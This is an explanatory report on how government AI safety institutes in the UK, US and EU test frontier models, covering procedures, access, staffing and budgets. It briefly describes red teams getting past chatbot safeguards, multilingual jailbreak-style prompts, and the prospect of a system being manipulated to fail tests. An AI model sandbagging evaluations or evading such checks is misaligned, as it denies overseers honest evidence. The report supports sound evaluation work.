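# How staff, computing and time limit AI model testing by national AI safety institutes

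## What does a government institute do when it tests an AI model before release?

An AI safety institute is a technical body inside a government that studies the most capable AI models and the harm they could do. It mainly uses evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do in a field such as hacking, biology or chemistry, or of how well the model's safeguards prevent misuse. The institutes concentrate on frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available at the time. In a pre-deployment test, an institute examines a frontier model, or a near-final version of it, before the developer releases it.

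*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the idea of a government AI safety institute to the UK's Foundation Model Taskforce. The UK government announced the taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, and then turned it into the AI Safety Institute, announced in November. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security", keeping the abbreviation AISI. UK AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

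The American institute has had three names. The Biden administration set it up in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. On 3 June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and turned its stated aims towards American competitiveness and foreign threats, according to Investing News' *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. By the autumn of 2026 it had become CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISI)* gives the full name. The likely reason for the change is an executive order of late September 2026, described in TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, that told federal agencies to write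 "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The titles of the institute's assessments still use CAISI, which is the more familiar name.

Neither institute can require companies to hand over a model. UK AISI has no legal power to compel them and depends on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In the autumn of 2026, it lost early access for 17 days after the White House asked developers to hold new models back from it. CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, and it added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (MeriTalk, *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*).

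In return, developers get an outside check of their safety claims, which is more credible than a check they do themselves. Government evaluators can also draw on national security information that a company does not hold, and they tell the developer about specific attacks to guard against.

### One test from start to finish

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes UK AISI's testing procedure. The institute does not say how many hours each step takes, so some of what follows about labour, computing and calendar time is inferred from what the work involves. Some numbers come from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which the institute published on 1 December 2026. It reports how three OpenAI models performed on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into).

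An institute does much of its work before it gets access to the model. Because a launch may be imminent once access begins, UK AISI writes, reviews and approves its experiments in advance, along with a draft of the report. The draft covers the route to harm under study, the tasks, the scoring rules, the baselines for comparison and the form of the headline claims. Research directors and outside advisers comment on it. UK AISI leaves only the final prompts and settings undecided, because they depend on how the particular model behaves.

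This work can take a great deal of expert labour. UK AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The US security company SpecterOps helped, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity authority, helped review the security design. The institute then tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, 10–13 November, if the dates in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, a secondary account in Spanish, are right. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so at the first attempt.

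**Agreeing access.** Even with a standing agreement, the institute and developer still have to settle which version of the model the evaluators will get for a particular test, when they will get it, and which safeguards will be switched off. They may also have to agree on what the developer can record. UK AISI wants guarantees that developers will not log its queries, because a developer that has seen the questions could, deliberately or not, train a later model on them. Negotiation takes some staff time, but the main burden is probably delay, since the institute cannot control how quickly the developer responds.

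**Secure onboarding.** An unreleased model is a commercial secret, and a record of how to extract dangerous help from it is even more sensitive. UK AISI therefore restricts each exercise to named people who need to know, and gives one code name to the company and another to the test. It also hires specialists to attack its own systems to find weaknesses. In the United States, the agreements allow testing in classified environments (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). In March 2026, CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Onboarding requires security staff and calendar time but very little computing.

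The first results usually come from **automated question sets**. The evaluators give the model many questions, from short ones to long tasks, to see whether it can instruct or coach someone in a dangerous field. A second language model grades the answers using a marking guide written by subject experts, and the institute checks its grades against those of human experts. Once the questions are written, running them takes mostly computing, and one team can cover many subjects. UK AISI warns against basing strong claims on these tests alone, because a list of questions does not resemble the way people use a model.

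In an **agent evaluation**, the model works through a task in many steps, using tools. The evaluators give it "scaffolding", software that lets it run commands, read the results and recover from errors. Many of UK AISI's agent tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a piece of data hidden in a target system, so a program can score success without human judgement.

Zero Energy is a large task in the same family. The model started on a machine with network access but no passwords for the company's domains, and had to obtain the research network administrator's scrambled password. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

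Twelve runs at the median length would take about 185 hours in total, and four days contain 96. If all twelve took place in those four days, the institute must have run several at once. More computing allows more attempts to run at the same time, but it does not shorten any one attempt. The median for the slower GPT-6 Astra was 42.6 hours, so a fault found only at the end of a run would have wasted nearly two days. The financial cost is small by comparison, at about $2,000 for the twelve runs by the same rough arithmetic.

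**Elicitation** means getting a model to show its full capability. Evaluators reword prompts, adjust settings, improve the scaffolding, look for ways around the safeguards and sometimes give the model extra training for the task. They can prepare the methods beforehand but can't tune them until they have the model, so staff must do this work within the testing window, the time between first access and the deadline for giving findings to the developer. Each variation they try also needs computing. Elicitation can overstate a model's capability if the team tunes and scores on the same tasks, so UK AISI uses separate tasks for each.

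In **expert red teaming**, people with knowledge of a field probe the model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. They may follow a scenario, such as the stages of a particular crime, and see which stages the model helps with. Or they may start from a broad goal (UK AISI's example is "make a lot of money") and see how far the model gets. Because red teaming relies on human effort, it covers fewer subjects than automated tests do, and evaluators usually try each scenario only once.

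An uplift study measures how much better people perform a task with the model than with existing tools such as an internet search. It takes even more work, because the organisers need participants, harmless stand-ins for harmful tasks and careful statistical analysis. UK AISI does not consider such studies practical for every subject, and it reserves the slowest methods for cases where quicker tests have found something worrying.

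**Checking the results.** A score means little without a comparison, so the institute compares models with human experts or novices, or with other models. Staff also have to check how the model got its score. In Zero Energy, a router set-up error let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine, without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. Diario TI reports that UK AISI's own review missed the error and that the next version of the range will correct it. The models still had to do the rest of the work, but they began from a better position than the designers intended. Finding such problems takes skilled staff, and the work comes late, when little time remains.

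The institute has to report to the developer while the developer can still act on the findings, so the main constraint on this step is calendar time. Drafting the report in advance helps. Deciding what to include is harder, because the developer needs enough detail to trust a finding and fix the problem, but the institute does not want to reveal its full method, and some findings touch on national security. Publication can come later. If Diario TI's dates are correct, GPT-6.2 Astra was on the market about two weeks before the public read about its performance on Zero Energy.

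### What access the evaluators need, and what a thin test misses

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters on top. Someone who tests only the public version cannot tell from a low score whether the model was unable to help or unwilling. UK AISI therefore asks for both the version the public will get and a "helpful only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. It also asks to switch other safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model by training it further on chosen examples, as a determined attacker might. It also wants regular conversations with the engineers who know the model best, and the developer's test results to compare with its own.

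How often the institutes get all of this is not public. NIST said in May 2026 that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, which suggests they do not always do so. The cyber safeguards were off for Zero Energy, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results do not describe the models as the public uses them, with safeguards on.

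Even with full access, a test that is too short or too narrow can miss a real ability. GPT-6 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 11 runs it completed, but the median time was 42.6 hours. If the institute had stopped every run after 36 hours, it would have recorded most of those successes as failures. UK AISI has also found that performance varies greatly between different areas of hacking, so a poor result in one area doesn't show that a model is weak in another. It has raised the possibility that someone could manipulate a future system to fail particular tests.

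A model's success in a test is therefore stronger evidence about its abilities than a failure. If a model breaks into the network, it is capable of doing so, barring errors in the set-up. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, which shows only that it could not break in with the tools, budget and help it had. UK AISI treats even its positive results as a minimum, and Help Net Security notes the institute's view that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve on them.

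### Testing after release, and why a test is not an approval

Both institutes also test models after release. The product is then final, and evaluators can watch how it performs in use and build baselines for judging its successors. They may need to test a model more than once, because its developer can add web search or other tools, and outsiders can find new ways to draw out its abilities.

An institute needs no permission to test an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer publishes so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI published an assessment of it. UK AISI also tested the model's hacking ability and found it level with closed models from four to seven months earlier. The drawback of testing after release is that nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them,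 whereas before release the developer can still strengthen a safeguard or postpone the launch.

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI licenses models, so a developer may release a model whatever the evaluators have found. This distinguishes a pre-deployment test from the inspection of a new drug or aircraft, though the two are similar enough to be confused. Araujo and colleagues list the lack of regulatory powers among the defining features of the early institutes, in contrast to the EU's AI Office, which does regulate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests, but the companies decided whether to fix each one.

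Institutes have a scientific reason, as well as a legal one, to be modest about their findings. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for an independent evaluation to certify a system as safe. It had begun to define capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that should trigger protective measures, but its long-term aim of linking each threshold to a set of tests was still some way off. A clean report therefore means that the testers did not find a particular danger with the methods and time they had.

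The usefulness of such a report depends on the staff who can design, run and interpret the tests, the computing available to run them, the time before the findings are due, and the access the developer chooses to give.

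## How many staff and how much money do the UK and US institutes have?

UK AISI has over 100 technical staff and a planned budget of £60m a year. CAISI gets $10m a year from Congress and probably has fewer than 40 people, though that headcount is inferred from other figures. Several other totals are in circulation, some many times larger. They differ mostly because they cover different years or organisations.

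### The British figures

UK AISI had more than 30 researchers in May 2024. In its annual report of 14 July 2026, DSIT (2026) said the institute had "grown to over a 100 technical staff".

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) claims "100+ technical staff" on its website and lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately, so its total staff must be higher. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported "roughly 100 employees", but that figure probably covers only technical staff. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, uses a ratio of six to ten technical staff for every support worker, which it considers typical of bodies like UK AISI. At that ratio, 100 technical staff would have 10 to 17 support workers, for a total of at least 110 to 117 before counting policy specialists.

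The money is better documented. In October 2025, DSIT (2025) published a budget for UK AISI of £66m for 2025/26 and £60m for each of the next four years. The department said the later sums were enough "to maintain current operations", but warned that all its figures were a guide and that it might move money between years. If the budget stays at £60m until 2030, it will buy a little less each year as prices and wages rise. UK AISI also has priority access to public supercomputers, which the budget does not appear to cover.

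The £240m figure is the sum of those four years at £60m each. DSIT's *55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* listed it among other multi-year totals, and some journalists then mistook it for a separate grant. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, wrote that the institute got £240m in 2025 and also has an annual budget of about £66m, which would lead a reader to think it had over £300m to spend in one year.

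The £360m in The New York Times is harder to explain. The newspaper called it "government money" backing the institute and did not say which years it covered. It is five or six times the annual budget, so it must be a total over several years, and it may include spending from before 2025. It matches the sum of the planned £240m and the £120m that the government added in the Budget of October 2026 only by coincidence, because The New York Times published its figure about five months before that announcement.

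The £120m is new money. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes it as "additional" and says it will pay for testing, research and the development of technical standards. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) confirms that it was in the Budget. The Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover. If the government spread it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it would add £40m a year and bring the institute's annual budget to £100m.

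### The American figures

CAISI received $10m in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, the last of which ended on 30 September, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also had a $10m loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends to federal agencies to improve their technology. IFP spreads the loan evenly over fiscal 2025 and 2026, which adds $5m a year and gives the commonly quoted operating budget of about $15m. The loan was for a narrower purpose than CAISI's general funding, but it covered building evaluation tools and testing models, so it is reasonable to count it.

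That $15m may be out of date, since the loan covered a period that has ended. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 8 November 2026) lists CAISI's allocation as $10m a year. Unless CAISI has found other money, its operating budget has fallen by a third.

The $55m figure that also appears in discussions of CAISI's funding is the amount Congress gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, for all its AI research and measurement work. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of the House of Representatives wrote that NIST had received $1.85bn in total, including $55m for AI, of which $10m was for CAISI.

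CAISI's headcount is less certain. The best evidence is *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy. It reported that UK AISI has "more than three times" CAISI's staff. That would mean CAISI had fewer than about 33 people if the comparison used the usual UK figure of roughly 100, or fewer than about 38 if it used a fuller count of about 115.

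CAISI's budget suggests a similar number. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and internal services, or about $454,000 once other overheads, contractors and computing are added. At that rate, $15m would pay for 33 people and $10m for 22. This check is rough, because IFP applies one salary to everybody and CAISI's budget may not include people on loan from other organisations, but it makes a staff of 60 or 70 look unlikely.

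| Institute | Date or period | Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | May 2024 | More than 30 | Researchers | UK AISI |
| UK AISI | May 2026 | Roughly 100 | "Employees", probably technical staff | The New York Times |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Over 100 | Technical staff | DSIT |
| UK AISI | 2025/26 | £66m | One year's budget | DSIT |
| UK AISI | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60m a year | Planned budget | DSIT |
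| UK AISI | October 2026 | £120m | Additional money, period not stated | HM Treasury |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Fewer than 33 to 38 | Staff (inference) | Calculated from Transformer |
| CAISI | Fiscal 2024 to 2026 | $10m a year | Money from Congress | FedScoop |
| CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | About $15m | Money from Congress plus half the loan | IFP |
| CAISI | November 2026 | $10m a year | Annual allocation | ABC News |

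These figures also explain why published comparisons of the two budgets disagree. At the New York Times's exchange rate of about $1.33 to the pound, £66m is $88m, or "almost six times" CAISI's $15m, as Transformer put it. The Associated Press called CAISI's budget one-eighth of the British one, which fits $10m against £60m, or $80m. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, puts the ratio at one-tenth. It compares CAISI's funding of $10m in mid-2025 with the UK institute's initial £100m, which was never an annual budget. The gap is large on any of these measures, but one-eighth is the best guide for late 2026, before counting any of the additional £120m.

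### How much of the budget goes on testing?

Testers' pay accounts for only part of a budget. UK AISI's £66m came to roughly £660,000 for each of its 100 technical employees. The top salary below its senior leadership is £145,000, so even if all 100 earned that much, their salaries would total £14.5m, or 22% of the budget. IFP multiplies American salaries by 1.8 to allow for benefits and internal services, and the same multiplier would raise the British share to about 40%. The rest has to cover support staff, contractors, computing, secure premises and probably grants (the institute says it can award more than £15m to outside researchers, but not over what period). Doubling the budget would not necessarily double the number of people testing models.

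The technical staff do not all test models either. UK AISI's website lists seven research areas. Some, such as cyber misuse and safeguards, lead directly to tests of particular models. Others include a good deal of work on solutions, such as how to keep control of an AI system whose aims differ from its owner's, or how society could become more resilient as AI spreads. Many researchers presumably do both, and the institute's published staff figure does not separate the two. In May 2026, The New York Times watched a group of four at the institute trying to get past one chatbot's safeguards.

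The closest thing to a breakdown is IFP's plan for a larger CAISI, which describes an ideal organisation. It divides $52m among four areas of work:

- $24.6m (47%) for developing evaluations and standards
- $13.7m (26%) for running evaluations and monitoring AI progress at home and abroad
- $10.2m (20%) for sharing findings, working with industry and representing the United States in standards bodies
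- $3.5m (7%) for bringing expertise into government

If UK AISI divided 100 technical staff in the same way, about 26 would run tests or monitor progress and 47 would build tests or write standards. At a CAISI of 33 people, about 9 would do the first kind of work and 16 the second. These figures are hypothetical, but they suggest how quickly a small institute runs out of people, since those nine would have to cover hacking, biology, chemistry and foreign models at the same time.

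### Recruiting and keeping staff

Both governments compete for staff with companies that pay far more. The New York Times found that many UK AISI employees had given up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. The institute's maximum salary of £145,000 is worth about $195,000. IFP's American benchmark is nearly the same at $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025 (grade GS-15, step 10). So, at least below the senior ranks, the UK seems to have more staff because it can afford many more salaries, not because it pays higher ones.

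Shares in AI companies can be a further obstacle to hiring. Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining the institute, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4bn at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 The New York Times was reporting that it could soon be worth $900bn. A researcher leaving an AI company for government could face the same choice over a smaller stake.

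Government can offer unusual work with some public purpose. Xander Davies, who was 25 in May 2026 and leads the red team at UK AISI, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. His team had recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and developers try to fix the weaknesses it reports. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, came from the British intelligence agency GCHQ, and other senior staff have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. CAISI also has well-known staff, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who previously led work on model alignment at OpenAI.

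Some staff at the UK institute call their time there a "tour of duty". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, used the same phrase in July 2026 when he told a House committee how CAISI should recruit. He said government struggles to hire, especially people who can test AI models, because they can easily earn more elsewhere.

Short stays make recruitment easier because people can give up a high salary for only two years. But an institute that relies on short stays has to keep recruiting just to stay the same size. If people stayed for two years on average, UK AISI would have to replace about 50 technical staff a year and CAISI about 16. The real average could be longer or shorter. New staff also need time to learn the institute's tools and, for some work, to get a security clearance.

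American agencies can use special routes to hire faster or pay more. Direct-hire authority lets an agency skip parts of the normal competition. "Excepted service" posts fall outside the usual civil service hiring rules, and NIST can pay senior scientists and technical leaders above the GS-15 limit. CAISI could also borrow staff from organisations such as universities, through temporary assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, or from other federal agencies, which can lend employees without charging for them. IFP regards borrowing as a stopgap that would not provide enough staff even for its smaller version of an expanded CAISI.

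CAISI has been losing people as well. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported departures and repeated changes of leadership. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. That would remove about a tenth of a staff of 33, and senior officials are the hardest to replace.

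Contractors can do some of the work that the institutes lack the staff to do. On 1 July 2025, DSIT signed a £5m contract with Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation, to research and evaluate models' ability to hack and to act autonomously. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), the official notice of the award, records 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized businesses. The notice gives an initial estimate of £2.5m, half the contract's final value, but no duration for the work.

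Institutes can hire contractors without being bound by civil service pay limits, and can let the contracts lapse when the need passes. Contractors are most useful for work that can be done in advance, such as building a test, as SpecterOps helped to do for Zero Energy. They are harder to use once an unreleased model arrives, because of UK AISI's need-to-know rule. Civil servants also have to choose the contractors and check their results, so a very small institute may lack the staff to manage much outside help.

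### What would a larger CAISI cost?

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give CAISI a permanent basis in law and authorise $20m a year. In the United States, authorising a budget only permits Congress to spend the money, and Congress must then provide it through a separate appropriation. The House Science Committee advanced the bill, sponsored by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's text (House Science Committee, 2026) would also rename the institute again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

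The $20m would double what CAISI gets from Congress, but it is only a third more than the $15m CAISI could spend in fiscal 2026. At IFP's average cost per person, it would pay for 44 people, about 11 more than $15m would. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the money would let CAISI do what it already does "a little bit better, and a little bit more". The legal status might help more than the money if it made recruits less afraid that a later administration would close CAISI.

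Obernolte thinks CAISI needs far more. At the July hearing he estimated "closer to $100 million a year", and a draft of a broader AI bill that he wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan contains the same figure. FedScoop reported that he offered an amendment to put $100m into H.R. 9363, then withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Two people familiar with the talks gave Transformer a different explanation, that a procedural rule limited the bill to the $20m ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. Both accounts may be true. Party disagreement does not seem to have been the obstacle, since Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said she would have supported the amendment. Obernolte did not attach a staffing plan to his $100m estimate.

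The Trump administration requested less for CAISI in its fiscal 2027 budget, at $27m. This included an $11m base and $16m for rapid testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. Officials prepared the request before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, two models whose hacking abilities alarmed Washington in the spring of 2026. In November, the Associated Press reported funding of $10m a year, which suggests that CAISI had not received the increase by then.

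IFP has made the most detailed cost estimates. Its "limited" CAISI would cost $26m a year, close to the administration's request, and could test new American and foreign models for the main dangers, including cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It would also set basic standards, but would have little time for industry or foreign partners. An "equipped" CAISI would cost $84m a year and run more tests more often. It could also work with the intelligence agencies on foreign AI projects and do everything else the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigns to CAISI.

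Both IFP budgets assume a cost of $350,000 per employee and set computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs. If the $52m for the four areas of work is all staff cost, the equipped plan would employ about 150 technical and policy specialists. That looks optimistic compared with UK AISI, whose £66m budget works out at about $880,000 per technical employee. At that rate, the plan's $84m would support only about 95. Part of the difference may be that the UK budget also pays for grants and research that IFP would leave to others.

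IFP also assumes that evaluations, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates", so staff could later move from building tests to running them. Zero Energy casts doubt on this assumption. UK AISI spent five months building the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it at the first attempt. A solved test can still be used to compare weaker models, but it can no longer measure improvement in the strongest ones. If hard tests go out of date within a year, CAISI will need its test builders permanently and IFP's figure is too low.

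FAS published its plan earlier, when CAISI had a budget of $10m and had been renamed only months before. The plan would create an enlarged "CAISI+" that would cost $67–155m a year, plus $155–275m to set up. It would have 80 to 150 technical staff, test models for catastrophic risks, fund research on controlling AI, and warn the president directly in an emergency. The lowest budget with the smallest staff works out at about $840,000 a year per technical employee, and the highest budget with the largest staff at about $1m. Both are much closer to the British figure than IFP's is.

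The set-up cost reflects FAS's view that CAISI should, for some evaluations, hold the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on its own computers. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards, so FAS proposes a facility cut off from outside networks and secure enough to resist attacks by foreign states. Experts cited in the memo thought that neither existing data centres nor the AI companies' own were secure enough. The cluster could be fairly small, with perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips.

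An institute that tests models through the developer's own systems could avoid most of that spending, but it would depend on the developer for access throughout the test. Even with an appropriation, the new capacity would take time to build. FAS expected the technical staff to be recruited and construction to start 12 to 18 months into its plan, with full capacity coming later. It suggested using the Department of Energy's classified computers in the meantime.

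## What can the other institutes test, and does sharing the work help?

Several other institutes can run tests on AI models, but their published joint work concerns models already on the market. The EU AI Office has stronger powers than any of them, because it has been able to demand access to a model since August 2026. Sharing work helps these bodies most with building tests and covering more languages. It helps much less when a developer gives one government an unreleased model and a few days to test it.

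### The EU's power to test

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose AI models. On 2 August 2026 it gained powers that neither UK AISI nor CAISI has. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office can now demand documents from developers, commission independent evaluations of their models (including access to source code), and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

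An evaluation comes fairly late in this process. The Commission starts with a formal request for information under Article 91 of the Act, asking a developer to show that it is complying. If the answers are not good enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer to reduce a risk or restrict the model's availability.

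The AI Office's first requests for information date from 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August, according to Mondaq. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. In November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In the first few months, the Commission sent written questions and apparently did not formally evaluate any model.

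This procedure suits models that are already on sale, but a developer a week or two from launch could release its model before the exchange of letters finished.

The EU's power may also not cover a model that a company keeps out of Europe. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that UK AISI said in a letter published in September 2026 that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The EU's powers were in force by then. One possible explanation for the lack of access is that the Act applies to models placed on the EU market. Another is the White House's reported request to keep new models from British testers.

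The European Commission's AI Office has legal powers, but it too has few evaluators. The Commission's *European AI Office* page listed more than 125 staff in May 2026, spread over six units, most of which do not test models. In a parliamentary reply reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, put the total at over 140, with over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds. On 28 July, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in the unit that evaluates models. On either count, the unit is about as big as all of CAISI.

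The Commission's safety unit and its unit for regulation and compliance had 71 people between them when the powers took effect, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported an expansion of 38 people, which is probably the same recruitment. If the Commission fills all these posts, the two units will have about 110 people, though many will be lawyers and policy specialists. A panel of 60 independent scientists also advises the office.

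The EU AI Office has also had difficulty recruiting. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, probably from 2025, reported that the safety unit had no head and the office had no lead scientific adviser. The office had still attracted good researchers, including one from Google and one from UK AISI, whose move strengthened the EU's testing team but weakened the UK's.

The AI Office fills some of the gap with contractors. In May 2025, the Commission invited bids for €9m of technical help, split into six lots, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The subjects included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and harmful manipulation. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, said that the office wanted outside help with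 its enforcement tasks, particularly assessing the risks that models pose.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, leads the group that won the CBRN lot. According to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the work will include threat models, benchmarks, assessments of frontier models, red teaming and regular briefings for the Commission. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, is developing evaluations of sociotechnical risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI (*AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*).

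€9m is not much for this range of subjects. It averages €1.5m per lot, which would pay for about five specialists for one year at IFP's figure for the cost per employee in the US, and fewer if the contracts run longer. DSIT's single £5m contract for research on hacking and autonomy is worth more than half the EU's total.

### What the national institutes have shown they can do

The clearest evidence about the smaller institutes comes from three joint testing exercises published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten government bodies that includes UK AISI and CAISI. The group was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did, based on the reports from those exercises.

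The table gives their findings for every member except the British and American institutes, and adds India. "Not checked" means a figure may well be public.

| Body | Exercises in which it ran models | Main recorded work | Staff, budget, computing and pre-release tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Third | Agent evaluations for hacking; analysis | Over 140 staff, of whom 36 to over 40 work on AI safety (mid-2026); €9m contractor tender (2025); rest not checked |
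| Singapore | All three | Led all three; ran the main tests on its own software | Not checked |
| Japan | Second | Co-led the multilingual tests; translation | Not checked |
| Australia | Second and third | Independent tests in Mandarin; hacking evaluations | Not checked |
| France | Third | Contributed tests; tried a different grading prompt | Not checked |
| South Korea | Third | Tested the effects of model size and settings | Not checked |
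| Canada | None recorded | Cantonese and Farsi translation and analysis | Not checked |
| Kenya | None recorded | Kiswahili analysis; ten new fraud tasks | Permanent team, but no dedicated computing on the public record; rest not checked |
| India | Not a member | None | Not checked |

Six of these bodies have therefore run models themselves, while Canada and Kenya have mainly supplied language skills, tasks and analysis. National wealth alone does not explain the difference, since Canada is rich. Adan and colleagues warn that the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's and do not show whether Canada and Kenya wanted a larger role.

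An institute can use testers it doesn't employ. For the second exercise, Australia used researchers from Data61, part of its national science agency CSIRO, according to the Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). An institute's own headcount could therefore understate what it can do, at least when the borrowed researchers are available.

An institute that runs a model in a joint exercise has the skills and computing for that test, but developers may not trust it with unreleased models. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The New York Times. Anthropic later offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission but is separate from the AI Office. So at least for that model, the institutes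 in Singapore, Japan and elsewhere had to rely on what UK AISI published.

### The three joint exercises

The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led a pilot in November 2024. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The American institute ran one of the benchmarks in 14 languages and found that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. Other members gave "input", but the report on the pilot does not name those members.

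The second, more ambitious exercise took place in February 2025. Singapore and Japan led the multilingual part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. The institutes wanted to know whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. They chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and 699 prompts covering violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules.

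The members translated these prompts into nine languages, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore ran all the tests on Moonshot, its open-source testing software. Another language model graded the answers, and people at the institutes checked its grades in their own languages.

Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in the other languages than in English, but within about 10 to 15 percentage points. Adan and colleagues report that the automated grader disagreed with people more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and in 18.9% of cases in Japanese. That finding is probably more useful to other institutes than the safeguard scores, because automated grading is one of the main ways to test many models with few people. The UK led a separate part of the exercise, on hacking, for which France supplied its own benchmark.

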